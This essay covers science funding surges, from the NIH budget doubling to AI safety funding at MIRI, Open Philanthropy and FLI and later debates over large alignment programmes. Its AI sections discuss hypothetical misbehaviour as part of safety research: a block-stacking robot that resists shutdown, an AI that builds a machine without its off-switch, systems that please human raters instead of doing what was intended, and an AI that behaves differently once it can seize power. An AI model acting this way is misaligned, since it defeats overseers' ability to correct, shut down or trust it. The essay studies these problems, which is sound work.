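NIH awarded more grants, and larger ones on average, and scientists responded by submitting more applications. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, about 25 per cent of applications succeeded throughout the doubling, so the extra money did little to improve an applicant's chances. Good Science's *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* reports that the success rate for research project grants, NIH's main type, rose slightly during the doubling, to above 30 per cent, and fell to 20 per cent or less within a couple of years of its end.

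Universities grew along with the budget. *Doubling Down* (Sampat, 2023) describes how academic medical centres expanded and many young researchers were hired on "soft money", salaries that last only as long as the grants that fund them. Because Congress sets NIH's budget each year, officials were also under pressure to spend the new money quickly.

Young scientists still found it hard to win grants of their own. The average age at which scientists won their first main NIH research grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Scientists aged 35 or younger received 22 per cent of these grants in 1980 and 3 per cent in 2005. Many people of that age worked as postdocs, researchers with a doctorate but a temporary job, in older scientists' laboratories. The trend began long before 1998, so the doubling did not cause it, but the extra money did not reverse it either.

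### The hard landing

When a research budget stops growing, the number of new grants can fall sharply. Most NIH grants run for several years, and NIH has usually paid for each year of a grant out of that year's budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has $100 million a year and every grant costs $1 million a year for four years. It can start 25 grants a year, because the other $75 million goes to grants from the previous three years. If its budget rises 15 per cent to $115 million, it can start 40 grants, 60 per cent more than before. If the budget stays at $115 million the next year, the agency has already promised $90 million to earlier grants and can start only 25 new ones, a drop of more than a third.

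Between 2003 and 2006, NIH protected the real value of its grants and made 20 per cent fewer new awards. Scientists sent in more proposals because each was less likely to succeed. By 2007 successful scientists were submitting about two proposals for every award. Freeman and Van Reenen worry that this competition favours safe, fashionable topics over big questions.

One explanation for the effect on jobs comes from a model that economists use for factories. Firms buy new machines when demand is growing and stop when they have enough, even if demand stays high. Research hiring works similarly. If a field loses 5 per cent of its researchers each year and grows by 15 per cent, it must hire 20 people for every 100 it has. When growth stops, it needs to hire only 5. People who start a doctorate while hiring is strong may finish after it has fallen. The number of postdocs rose quickly during the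 doubling, and they suffered much of the harm when it ended. NIH also cut the number of lead scientists in its own laboratories by 9 per cent.

Growing quickly is itself expensive. Freeman and Van Reenen point out that economists often assume the cost of expanding rises with the square of its speed. On that assumption, hiring 100 people in one year costs 10,000 units, whereas hiring 20 a year for five years costs 2,000 in total. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that sharp increases are sometimes justified, and a funder facing a deadline might reasonably pay the difference, but medical research in 1998 had no deadline.

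The later decline reversed only part of the doubling, so the claim that it largely undid the increase is overstated. According to Congressional Research Service figures, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had lost about a fifth of its gain in purchasing power by 2007. Even at the low point in 2015, its budget bought 30 per cent more than in 1998. Laboratories were in trouble mainly because they had hired in expectation of growth that then stopped.

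Freeman and Van Reenen suggested adding a small amount to each grant, which universities would save to support researchers when budgets levelled off. Within months of their article, Congress instead created another surge, giving NIH an extra $10.4 billion to commit during 2009 and 2010 as part of its response to the recession. When that money ran out in 2011, NIH's purchasing power fell by 18 per cent in a year, based on figures in Johnson's *Brief History of NIH Funding* (2013).

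Slower growth would probably have spared many young researchers, but it does not necessarily make grants easier to win. Congress raised NIH's budget by 3 to 9 per cent every year from 2016 to 2023, and the success rate for research project grants stayed close to 20 per cent.

### Higher pay or more researchers

Money can also disappear into salaries. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts from a simple equation:

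E = N × w

If salaries are the only cost, research spending equals the number of researchers times their average pay. If the number of qualified people is fixed, all the extra spending goes to higher pay. The funder can still hire more researchers, but only by taking them from other employers.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this with survey data on American wages. Between 1980 and 1984, during a military build-up, federal research spending rose by 11 per cent relative to the size of the economy. Goolsbee's estimates, which Romer reports, imply that the increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. A funder who spent 11 per cent more on salaries while pay rose by 6.2 per cent could hire only about 4.5 per cent more people.

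The differences between professions make Goolsbee's explanation more convincing. Postrel (1999), in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, reports that Goolsbee found pay also rose for mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. A general economic boom would probably have raised pay in all these professions.

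Postrel also writes that most federal research money went into higher salaries. Goolsbee himself concludes, more mildly, that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, which would mean that roughly a quarter to a third of the apparent benefit is not real. The higher wages also reduce research outside the programme, because companies without federal money must pay them too.

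The NIH doubling probably did not have a large effect of this kind. The prices that biomedical researchers paid, including salaries, rose by about 18 per cent from 1998 to 2003 and by more than 22 per cent over the next five years, when the budget was growing much more slowly. One reason may be that people came from abroad to fill the new jobs, since the number of postdocs born overseas grew fastest. Romer describes a similar response in the previous decade. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of American citizens earning doctorates in natural science and engineering each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number of foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000.

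Romer proposes addressing a shortage of researchers by paying for training. He cites computer science as a success, because government support helped establish it as a university subject in the 1960s. But such a policy is slow, and four decades later he thought people were still discovering how much that support had been worth.

### The price of a new subject

A funder can try to attract scientists from other subjects instead of waiting for students. The National Cancer Institute did this with its cancer virus contracts. The economist Kyle Myers measured how much this costs by studying competitions in which NIH chose a topic and set aside money for it, usually $2–3 million. He compared each topic with scientists' earlier work and looked at who applied.

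Scientists cared about the money, but they cared much more about how close the topic was to their existing work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1 per cent of scientists closest to the topic had about 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile. In a draft abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimates that getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation, which he calls a small difference in subject, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

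Myers wrote in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) that winners published more than losers and moved closer to the topic NIH wanted, but that both effects faded after four to five years. He suggested that a lasting change might require much larger sums.

The published version of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) finds that the scientists who pursued this targeted money were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost. The extra cost alone is therefore not a reason for NIH to stop choosing topics. But NIH could usually find scientists who already worked on something similar. The founder of a new field may have no such scientists to recruit, and would presumably have to pay more or start with people who have not yet chosen a subject.

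### When a field becomes crowded

Even if a funder does find the people, new ideas may struggle in a field that grows very large. *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), by Johan Chu and James Evans, draws on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers in a year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already well known, and the list of its most-cited papers changed less. Chu and Evans think that researchers with too much to read fall back on work that everyone recognises, so a new idea has less chance of gaining attention gradually.

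Citations measure attention, and a stable list of highly cited papers could also mean that a field has found some lasting truths. Fields also differ in age and subject, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. The problem is most relevant to fields that publish tens of thousands of papers a year. American polio research had only a handful of qualified virologists in 1938 and could have grown many times over before anyone had too much to read.

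### What extra money produced

None of this means that extra medical research was worthless. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2015), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues asked whether NIH money leads drug and biotechnology companies to patent more inventions. A simple comparison of well-funded and poorly funded subjects would be misleading, because NIH may give more to subjects that already look promising, where companies might have patented more anyway.

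They avoided this problem by using NIH's rules. A committee of specialists in one area of science judges each application, but the application then competes for the budget of an institute that covers a group of diseases. A proposal on a bacterium that causes stomach cancer, for example, might go to specialists in bacteria and then compete for the National Cancer Institute's money. Its chances depend partly on which other proposals happen to compete that year. Some areas therefore receive more money than others for reasons that have little to do with their promise. The researchers could compare what companies patented afterwards, allowing for differences between diseases, areas of science and years.

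An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to two to three additional patents. A patent does not guarantee a medicine, and many never earn anything, but a company pays for a patent only if it thinks the invention is worth protecting. Counting patents also captures benefits that a count of scientific papers would miss.

The estimate is good evidence that NIH money helps, but it can't simply be scaled up to the doubling. An area that gets an unexpected $10 million can hire people from neighbouring areas. When all areas get more money at once, they compete for the same people, so the return on each dollar may be lower.

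Studies of individual grants can understate the effect of funding. Winning an NIH grant worth about $1.7 million leads a researcher to publish only about one more paper over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. But many of those who lose probably find money elsewhere, so the small difference between winners and losers is weak evidence of what would happen if nobody had funding.

Bhaven Sampat, who worked on the patent study, calls the effects of the doubling mixed at best in a 2023 commentary. That judgement is compatible with the study's, because extra research can be valuable on average even if Congress raised funding too quickly and then stopped the increases too suddenly.

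### Fewer grants from a flat budget, 2025–2026

In 2025 NIH began to spend half of its money for new research project grants on awards that it pays in full at the start. Paid this way, the four-year grant in the earlier example would take $4 million from the first year's budget instead of $1 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH estimated that its 2025 budget would support 6,095 new grants, 40 per cent fewer than the 10,086 in 2024, although the total budget fell by only 0.6 per cent. Part of the fall in new grants should be temporary, because grants that NIH has already paid in full take no money from later budgets.

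NIH was also late in committing its 2025 budget. Between February and June 2025, it committed $8 billion less than in the same months of 2024, but it had committed almost all of the budget by the end of the fiscal year in September.

For 2026, President Trump asked Congress to cut NIH's budget by 40.6 per cent, to $27.9 billion. That is slightly more in dollars than NIH had in 2003, but it would have bought less research than the 1996 budget, before the doubling began. NIH expected to make only 4,312 new grants with it. Congress provided $47.5 billion and barred NIH from spending more on grants paid in advance than it did in 2025. The 2026 budget still buys about 10 per cent less research than the 2003 budget.

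## AI safety research and its first large grants, 2000–2022

When Congress began to double the NIH budget, tens of thousands of medical researchers already knew what they would do with a grant. AI safety had no organisation of its own before Yudkowsky and others founded MIRI, which was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. For much of that time, the only other people working on the subject were a few philosophers, most of them at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom opened in Oxford in 2005.

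As part of its early outreach, MIRI helped run a conference called the Singularity Summit. Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky went on to lead, credits MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth by 2001, when very few others paid attention to it.

### Theory before design

MIRI's leaders bet that a theory of safe AI had to come before any safe design. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute when it turned to research, compared the problem to autopilot software. Engineers choose an autopilot's whole structure so that they can guarantee how it behaves. He expected the quickest route to powerful AI to be instead a jumble of machine learning programs built without such guarantees in mind.

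MIRI therefore studied idealised reasoners, in what it later called agent foundations research. Its staff asked how to build a system that achieves a given result if computing power were unlimited (MIRI, 2016), and paid less attention to whether a real computer could run it.

Part of the bet was about serial time, the time needed for work that has to be done in sequence. In MIRI's 2013 case for funding the research, Muehlhauser worried that influential people would ignore the danger until AI was only a few decades away, and that it would then be very hard to develop the mathematics in time. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about who should use the results. Yudkowsky was more inclined to think that MIRI should build the safe AI itself, so they agreed on a mission statement under which MIRI would do so "as necessary".

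One early problem was how a program could verify that an improved version of itself would act safely. Suppose a program acts only when it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe, and it can hand over to a faster version that uses the same rule and axioms. The faster version will prove things the old one hasn't, so the old one can't check every proof in advance. It needs a general guarantee that any action its successor proves safe really is safe.

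In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system of this kind can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The old program therefore cannot trust its successor in general, even though the two reason in the same way. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would have to choose a still weaker one, and so on.

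Yudkowsky did not think this "Löbian obstacle" was a big obstacle to building AI, and he thought it might have a simple solution. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on, unlike almost everything else in the subject. He estimated that stating the problem had been about half the work of solving it. MIRI could not hire many mathematicians until someone had found problems to give them, which limited what it could do with money.

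### The conversation of October 2013

Karnofsky thought MIRI might have the wrong strategy, and in October 2013 he asked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to explain it. He brought Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, and Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a transcript of their discussion.

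Yudkowsky planned to gather people who could identify the theoretical problems that had to be solved to build a safe AI, and to find enough money to pay them. Muehlhauser added that technical work attracted more capable people, and more academics, than strategy work did. Karnofsky replied that the problem was too hard for any team Yudkowsky could train, and that it had to become an academic field like string theory, with many brilliant people working independently. Yudkowsky would have liked that, but he couldn't imagine everyone knowing how to build a safe AI without someone having known how to build an unsafe one five years earlier.

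They argued longest about whether developers must build safety in from the start. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in a design they could add it. Building it in from the start would need the least technical work, but someone would first have to persuade the developers to do it.

Amodei asked whether a safe AI could include a vision program that Google had built without considering safety. Yudkowsky said it could, and that it could also include a program that searched for proofs, since people can check a proof without trusting its source. He objected only to adding safety later to the parts that choose actions or rewrite the system. The disagreement was therefore narrower than it had first appeared, though it still covered the most important parts of the system.

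He did not think testing could settle the matter. Someone who has drawn a thousand good items from a barrel can trust the next one only if it comes from the same barrel, and an AI that has become far more capable than its designers is in a situation that no earlier test covered. Mistaken values are also harder to notice than mistaken beliefs. An AI that thinks objects fall upwards will soon fail at something and reveal the error, but an AI with slightly wrong goals may succeed at everything it tries.

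Steinhardt and Amodei thought that an AI brittle enough to confuse happiness with smiles would fail long before it became dangerous. Karnofsky accepted that somebody would have to solve the philosophical problems, but expected them to be far easier to solve with better AI to experiment on. He wanted a laboratory "where you're able to poke your AI", and thought it odd to attempt the work through theory alone.

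Amodei eventually called transparency the "linchpin" of the debate, meaning how well people can understand what happens inside an AI system. Yudkowsky largely agreed, and said that if safe AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. He was pessimistic because developers first look for a program that works and only then try to understand it. He also suggested that neural networks had lost out to other approaches, but Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around". Steinhardt was right, and Yudkowsky's mistake mattered because a theory of idealised reasoners is hard to apply to a neural network.

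Near the end, Yudkowsky proposed the concrete problem of designing an AI that lets people shut it down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's goal is to stack as many blocks as possible. It expects to stack 100 by evening, or only 40 if someone switches it off at noon. Pushing the person's hand away would take as long as stacking one block, which still leaves 99, so the robot does it.

The designers could give the robot a bonus, counted in blocks, for being switched off. With a bonus below 59 blocks it still resists, and with a bonus above 60 it does better by getting itself switched off than by working. Only a bonus between 59 and 60 gives the right behaviour, and that range moves whenever the robot's forecast changes.

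Steinhardt suggested a program that checks an input every thousand steps and stops if the input is a 1. Yudkowsky answered that this would be a property of the machine the AI ran on, and that a capable AI would build itself another machine without that property. By the end, Steinhardt agreed that the hard version was important, but he thought researchers would have to solve several other problems before making progress on it.

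### More people or real systems

At about this time, a research fellow at MIRI also doubted that a small team had to solve the problem. The fellow argued that if a small group could solve it in a few decades, a large part of the AI community could do so in a fraction of the time once mobilised, and that people would be more likely to mobilise as AI came visibly closer. AI systems could help too. If 10 to 50 people could finish in under 50 years, a few hundred systems that were only slightly better than people, but ran 1,200 times as fast, could finish in less than a month.

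If this argument is right, serial time matters much less, because 50 years of consecutive steps would take about 15 days at that speed. But the argument assumes that the systems are good at the work. Another participant thought the hard part was philosophy, and that such systems would probably be better at making AI more powerful than at making it safe. People would also have very little time to check the systems' work. The fellow suggested giving the systems small tasks that people or other programs could check, such as proving one step of a theorem.

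The fellow still thought MIRI was worth funding. He believed it had lowered the risk of catastrophe by less than ten percentage points, and that even a much smaller reduction would justify its budget. Large numbers of researchers can also start faster if someone has already described the problem, much as American virologists could use tissue culture quickly because the polio foundation had already trained them.

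Karnofsky's preference for real systems became a common argument. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall hearing in 2015 that nobody could solve alignment without AI systems to study. They say people used this as an excuse to start AI companies. They think the argument made somewhat more sense then than it does now, when existing models would keep researchers busy for decades.

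Their complaint is about how fast companies kept building, which is compatible with Karnofsky's point. Researchers did learn a great deal from real systems, but a donor who paid to build such systems for research would also have shortened the time left to study them.

### Thirty-seven projects

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run organisation in Boston, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), FLI planned to distribute about $6 million in a first round, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. The physicist Max Tegmark, one of FLI's founders, announced the results that July. His *And the winners are…* (2015) reports almost 300 proposals and 37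 winning teams, who would share about $7 million over three years.

That came to more than $2 million a year, more than the whole field had spent in 2014. But many projects received only about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was too little to pay for one graduate student. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports a grant of $49,310 to pay for a part-time researcher for a year.

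The rules probably discouraged some good applicants. FLI told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it capped universities' overhead charges at 15 per cent. Some applicants from leading institutions dropped out between rounds despite having strong proposals. Open Philanthropy suspected that these withdrawals partly explained why the winning projects included rather little work on deep learning, the use of large neural networks, which soon became the main way of building AI.

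Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that after a year and a half the teams had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or attended 87 workshops. The table gives the foundation's rough judgement of the projects, though its groups do not cover all 37.

| Projects | Number | Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to help the field grow | 4 | Particularly promising |
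| Other promising projects | 9 | It might have funded them itself, and they probably needed this money |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | It would probably not have funded them, and some might have happened anyway |
| Run by people in effective altruism | 8 | They would quite possibly have done similar work anyway |
| Training programmes | 2 | Valuable, and it later funded both itself |

Open Philanthropy had low confidence in these ratings because it had not examined the projects in depth. Daniel Dewey, who made some of the ratings, had also helped run the competition before he joined the foundation. He and his colleagues had become more worried about researchers who relabeled their existing work as AI safety without changing it. A new field is vulnerable to this when it tries to attract established scientists, because they know how to write winning proposals and the funder has few experts who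 can recognize relabeled work.

Most people in the field had ties to one another. Amodei, by then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, sat on the review panel. He pushed for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Another of Open Philanthropy's paid advisers was among the applicants. Muehlhauser had left MIRI for GiveWell, and his successor at MIRI, Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Similar ties had damaged the cancer virus programme. Open Philanthropy at least published its ties, and a year later it turned down most of what MIRI wanted.

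### Half a million dollars for MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015. The foundation asked MIRI for its best recent work and received five results. Each of the four written papers went to two of the foundation's four technical advisers (Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah) for review, and the foundation commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research.

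Reviewers mostly found MIRI's work difficult but unimpressive, though one called a paper on programs that reason about themselves technically impressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to world-changing AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly to recognize its early work on the alignment problem and partly in case the reviewers were wrong.

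MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time to understand the work. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' low opinion of its progress was weak evidence. Some outsiders thought the comparison with a student unfair, since finding a precise way to state a problem can take longer than solving it. Amodei and Steinhardt had also argued against MIRI's strategy in 2013, so they had formed a view of it before the review. But these objections do not affect the advisers' point about deep learning, which depended on how developers would build AI and not on the quality of MIRI's proofs.

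MIRI was much more pleased with its progress. In 2015 Soares had named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. His colleague Scott Garrabrant soon developed "logical induction", a way to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. For example, a reasoner should give a distant digit of pi a 10 per cent chance of being 7 until it can calculate the digit. Soares counted logical induction as serious progress on two of the five problems, and perhaps three. When someone asked MIRI that October where it disagreed with the foundation's advisers, Soares cited this assessment as one of the points.

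In 2017 Dewey estimated that if MIRI's kind of theory reached maturity and people did little other alignment research, the theory would have about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping developers build aligned AI. Allowing for other research, he lowered this to about 10 per cent. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped to fix or design a real AI system. He thought it more promising to train systems on human examples and feedback, an approach that suited the AI people were already building.

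Soares replied with an example from the programming language C. In the early 1970s its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security faults decades later. Soares feared that AI developers without a theory would make similar choices. This is a good argument for understanding a system early, though the C programmers found their mistake by using the language.

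Dewey put the chance that a finished theory would be useful at 10 per cent. A donor would have to multiply this by the chance that MIRI could finish one, which Dewey did not estimate. He still wanted someone to support the work at about its current size, because few other funders would and because a small team could show whether he had underrated it. The theorists could also have used more money immediately, whereas other safety research needed a lot of time from the foundation's own staff.

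### MIRI's verdict on itself

MIRI's funding grew. In 2017 it began a new set of projects that aimed to build AI on foundations other than today's machine learning, and set out to hire about ten researchers in two years. MIRI (2019) reports that donations helped it double its research team, with eight more research staff and a ninth about to start. By 2020 it was spending over $7.4 million a year, about four and a half times as much as in 2015. Despite its reservations, Open Philanthropy provided $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million MIRI received that year.

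In December 2020 Soares wrote that the new work had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main effort. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he did not know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong. The team had also been moving too slowly for the time they thought was left.

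The verdict covers the projects that began in 2017, not all of agent foundations, which MIRI continued on a smaller scale. But the new projects were MIRI's main effort, and it kept most of the work secret. Outside researchers therefore couldn't correct the work as it happened or learn much from its failure. The polio foundation had also funded ten years of disappointing research, but virologists could read the results.

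MIRI easily hired researchers with the money but, by its own account, made little progress. Part of the reason may be that some of the work had to be done in sequence, so adding people could not speed it up. Another possible reason is that all its approaches lacked the same idea, in which case doubling the team would not have helped. In 2021, when the institute was still looking for a plan, two donors from the cryptocurrency world gave it nearly $20 million. From 2023 it prioritized policy and communication over research, and MIRI (2024) says alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time.

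### Where the working techniques came from

In 2013 Steinhardt mentioned programs that infer a person's preferences from how they drive, such as a preference for smooth roads over slippery ones. Yudkowsky pointed out that programmers had already specified which roads were slippery. Steinhardt said he knew of nobody working on the general problem of how an AI could learn what to value, and Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in 30 years.

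Four years later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Christiano and Amodei, published a way to train a neural network on human preferences. They used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one in each. One network learned to give every clip a score that predicted these choices, and the robot then practised to raise its score. In simplified form, the chance that the person prefers clip A to clip B is

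e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, this gives 73 per cent. The robot learned its backflip from about 900 human choices.

OpenAI later applied the technique to language models. It trained a model to predict text, then adjusted it to give answers that people preferred. In early 2022, people preferred a model trained this way to one more than a hundred times larger that had not been adjusted, and ChatGPT followed that November. Developers had added some safety to a system that nobody had designed for it, which is close to what Steinhardt had thought possible in 2013.

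The success of training AI on human preferences does not prove Yudkowsky wrong about much more capable AI. People can choose the better of two backflips, but they may not be able to judge work they don't understand, and a system can learn to please them instead of doing what they intend. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work on this problem. The technique also made language models far more useful to customers, so it probably sped up the development of the systems it was meant to make safer.

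Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. People at the 2013 meeting ended up arguing about it under the name "transparency". Olah did much of the early work at Google, where he and his colleagues made pictures of what individual parts of an image-recognition network respond to. He continued at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he co-founded.

Companies therefore paid for most of the development of both techniques. Google owned DeepMind and employed Olah, while OpenAI began as a nonprofit with money from Musk and other technology investors. Philanthropists played a smaller part. FLI's 2015 grants funded three projects on how AI could learn what people want, including one led by Christiano, and a fourth on systems that explain their decisions. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, sixty times its first grant to MIRI.

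Much more money in 2005 would probably not have produced either technique. By 2000, researchers had published the basic idea of inferring goals from behaviour, but the backflip experiment needed neural networks that could learn complicated movements, and those networks became practical only in the 2010s. Interpretability researchers had little to study before then. Alignment researchers, like machine translation researchers, had to wait for computing power that other people were paying for.

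### People, problems and attention

The small early budgets seem better spent if the aim was to start a field. Christiano worked with MIRI on its mathematics from 2012, years before the backflip experiment. Evan Hubinger was working at MIRI in 2020 when he compared eleven proposals for building safe AI, most of them based on machine learning. He later led a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's safety methods. Open Philanthropy thought in 2016 that MIRI had helped several other useful researchers get started. This fits Ord's advice to spend early money on people and direction more than on solutions.

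MIRI's statements of the problem also outlasted its theories. Academics and companies took up its question of how to build an AI that lets people shut it down, and researchers at FHI and DeepMind worked on it together. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist at Berkeley, made aligning AI with human values a central theme of his research. In these cases, others could use a clear question from MIRI without accepting its view of how to answer it.

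It is harder to credit anyone with the attention AI safety received. After FLI's conference and grants, the US National Science Foundation included similar language in a call for proposals, which Russell had argued for. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link between the grants and a US military programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence. It believed that early attention had done some harm too, because MIRI's undiplomatic writing had made some mainstream researchers dismiss the alignment problem, or avoid it for fear of being associated with the institute.

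MIRI's most valuable contribution to the field's funding may have been its arguments with Karnofsky. Its conversations with his staff contributed to Open Philanthropy's decision to fund AI safety at all. Estimated yearly spending on AI safety rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to about $9 million in 2017 and $40 million in 2019, though the estimates used different definitions of the field. In 2022 Open Philanthropy alone spent about $73 million. The FTX Future Fund, a new charity, gave roughly another $32 million between February and August, and closed in November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

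## Large programmes for AI alignment, 2022–2026

By 2022 some people in AI safety were thinking about budgets hundreds of times larger than Open Philanthropy's. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* (van Merwijk, 2022) describes a scenario in which leading AI scientists take the danger seriously only when some company is within months or a few years of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. They agree that AGI could well end in catastrophe unless someone works out how to build it safely. A project then begins with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, dozens of the best scientists and many assistants.

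Van Merwijk asked what would have to exist before such a project could work, without arguing that it was likely or desirable. He found two things missing in 2022. Scientists did not agree on what the problem was, so few of the best would want to join, even for very large sums. They also had no broad plan for building safe AGI that a large team could refine. He doubted that 40 well-funded top scientists could solve the problem in a few years, because conceptual work is hard to divide among many people. He therefore recommended research to clarify the danger and research to narrow down the possible approaches.

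In his scenario, a crash programme starts only after a method has begun to take shape. This supports spending modestly early on and very heavily later, roughly as the United States did on the atomic bomb.

In the comments on the post, one reader argued that physicists in 1942 mainly lacked two numbers, the critical mass of uranium-235 and the rate at which a plant could separate it. They could roughly estimate how long a bomb would take by dividing the first by the second. Nobody knows which quantities would give a similar estimate for alignment, and van Merwijk agreed that the theory of the bomb had been far more advanced. Another reader wanted to develop ways of reading an AI's beliefs and use them to find out whether the AI expected a catastrophe if it had internet access. If it did, governments might be willing to restrict AI development as well as pay for research, which could give the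 project 30 years instead of 5.

### The case for scaling at once

A field may lack a plan because too few people are working on one. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI's alignment research that year, used an estimate of 300 people working full-time on technical AI safety, and he thought perhaps 100,000 worked on machine learning as a whole. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on its team for aligning AI that people can no longer supervise. He thought most other alignment researchers were either doing theory that had little to do with real systems or improving techniques that would predictably fail on more capable ones.

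Aschenbrenner wanted billion-dollar efforts like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that helped companies develop Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. He compared existing alignment research to a few small grants for basic vaccine science. The comparison assumes much of what is in dispute, because vaccine developers in 2020 knew the principle behind their work, had several approaches to try, and could run trials to find out which vaccines worked.

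His better argument was that the effort put into alignment up to then would not have been enough to build GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, so the field's slow progress was almost no evidence about whether a larger effort could solve alignment. Cotton-Barratt's model leads to a similar conclusion, since spending a small sum without success rules out only a small part of the range of possible costs.

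One critic replied that nobody had shown alignment to be possible, given how deeply people disagree about values, and that the promise of a solution encouraged companies to build more powerful AI. Aschenbrenner had an easier goal, to make AI reliably do what its operator tells it. That avoids much of the disagreement about values, but it does not answer the critic's point about encouraging companies.

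Other advocates of very large projects disputed the common view that the field was short of talent rather than money, pointing out that finding and training talented people also costs money. They suggested a guaranteed income for alignment researchers, a rent-free town for them all to live in, and a network of universities for the subject. A cheaper suggestion was an office of people who would check researchers' mathematical results and write them out formally. These ideas let a donor spend a great deal without choosing a theory of alignment, but the donor would still have to decide who counts as an alignment researcher.

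### Telling real solutions from false ones

Soares thought that any large institution would fail at this kind of decision. In 2023 he imagined that governments had somehow halted AI development and now had to decide which groups could continue. Officials might manage by following scientific opinion if several groups had shown that they understood existing AI systems in detail. A group could show this by hand-writing a program that does part of what a trained network does, or by predicting a system's strange failures before anyone had seen them.

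He expected them to face a much more confusing situation. One company would point out that its AI rarely said anything offensive. Another would have tests in which its AI showed no ability to deceive people, and a third would promise to have its AIs solve alignment. The right answer might be that nobody understood the systems well enough to continue, but applicants with money and influence would have no reason to say so.

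Soares also did not think that officials could settle the matter by testing. Someone might govern a town honestly as a trial, watched by people who could remove them, and still abuse control of an army. An AI may likewise behave differently once it has a real chance to take power, so researchers would need a theory that was right the first time. He concluded that people should stop building more capable AI altogether, and did not think a pause for alignment research would be enough.

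In a related argument, another alignment researcher predicted that if a government put $100 billion into alignment, people whose projects were about alignment only in name would soon make up more than 90 per cent of the field. They would go on to review grants and train newcomers, so the field's standards for good work would drift away from what was useful. Cancer research can survive a lot of poor work because clinical trials eventually show whether a treatment helps people, but alignment has no equivalent test.

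Several people answered that even very inefficient fields produce more when they are larger. One argued that 300 perfectly coordinated cancer researchers would achieve much less than the real field does. An invented example shows how both sides can be partly right. If 300 people work on alignment and half do useful work, the field has 150 useful researchers. If it grows to 3,000 and only a tenth do useful work, it has 300, twice as many. But a newcomer who picks a supervisor at random now has a 90 per cent chance of learning from someone whose work is useless. The good researchers may also have trouble finding one another.

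The critics of public funding also had to explain why other publicly funded subjects do well. France pays for many permanent university posts and has won almost as many Fields Medals in mathematics as the United States. Machine learning also grew very large without stalling. But mathematicians can check a proof, and machine learning researchers can see whether a program works. An alignment paper may contain a correct proof about an imaginary system that no real AI resembles. The researcher who gave the warning expected a large sum to speed up AI development, but accepted that it might still do some good if it did not.

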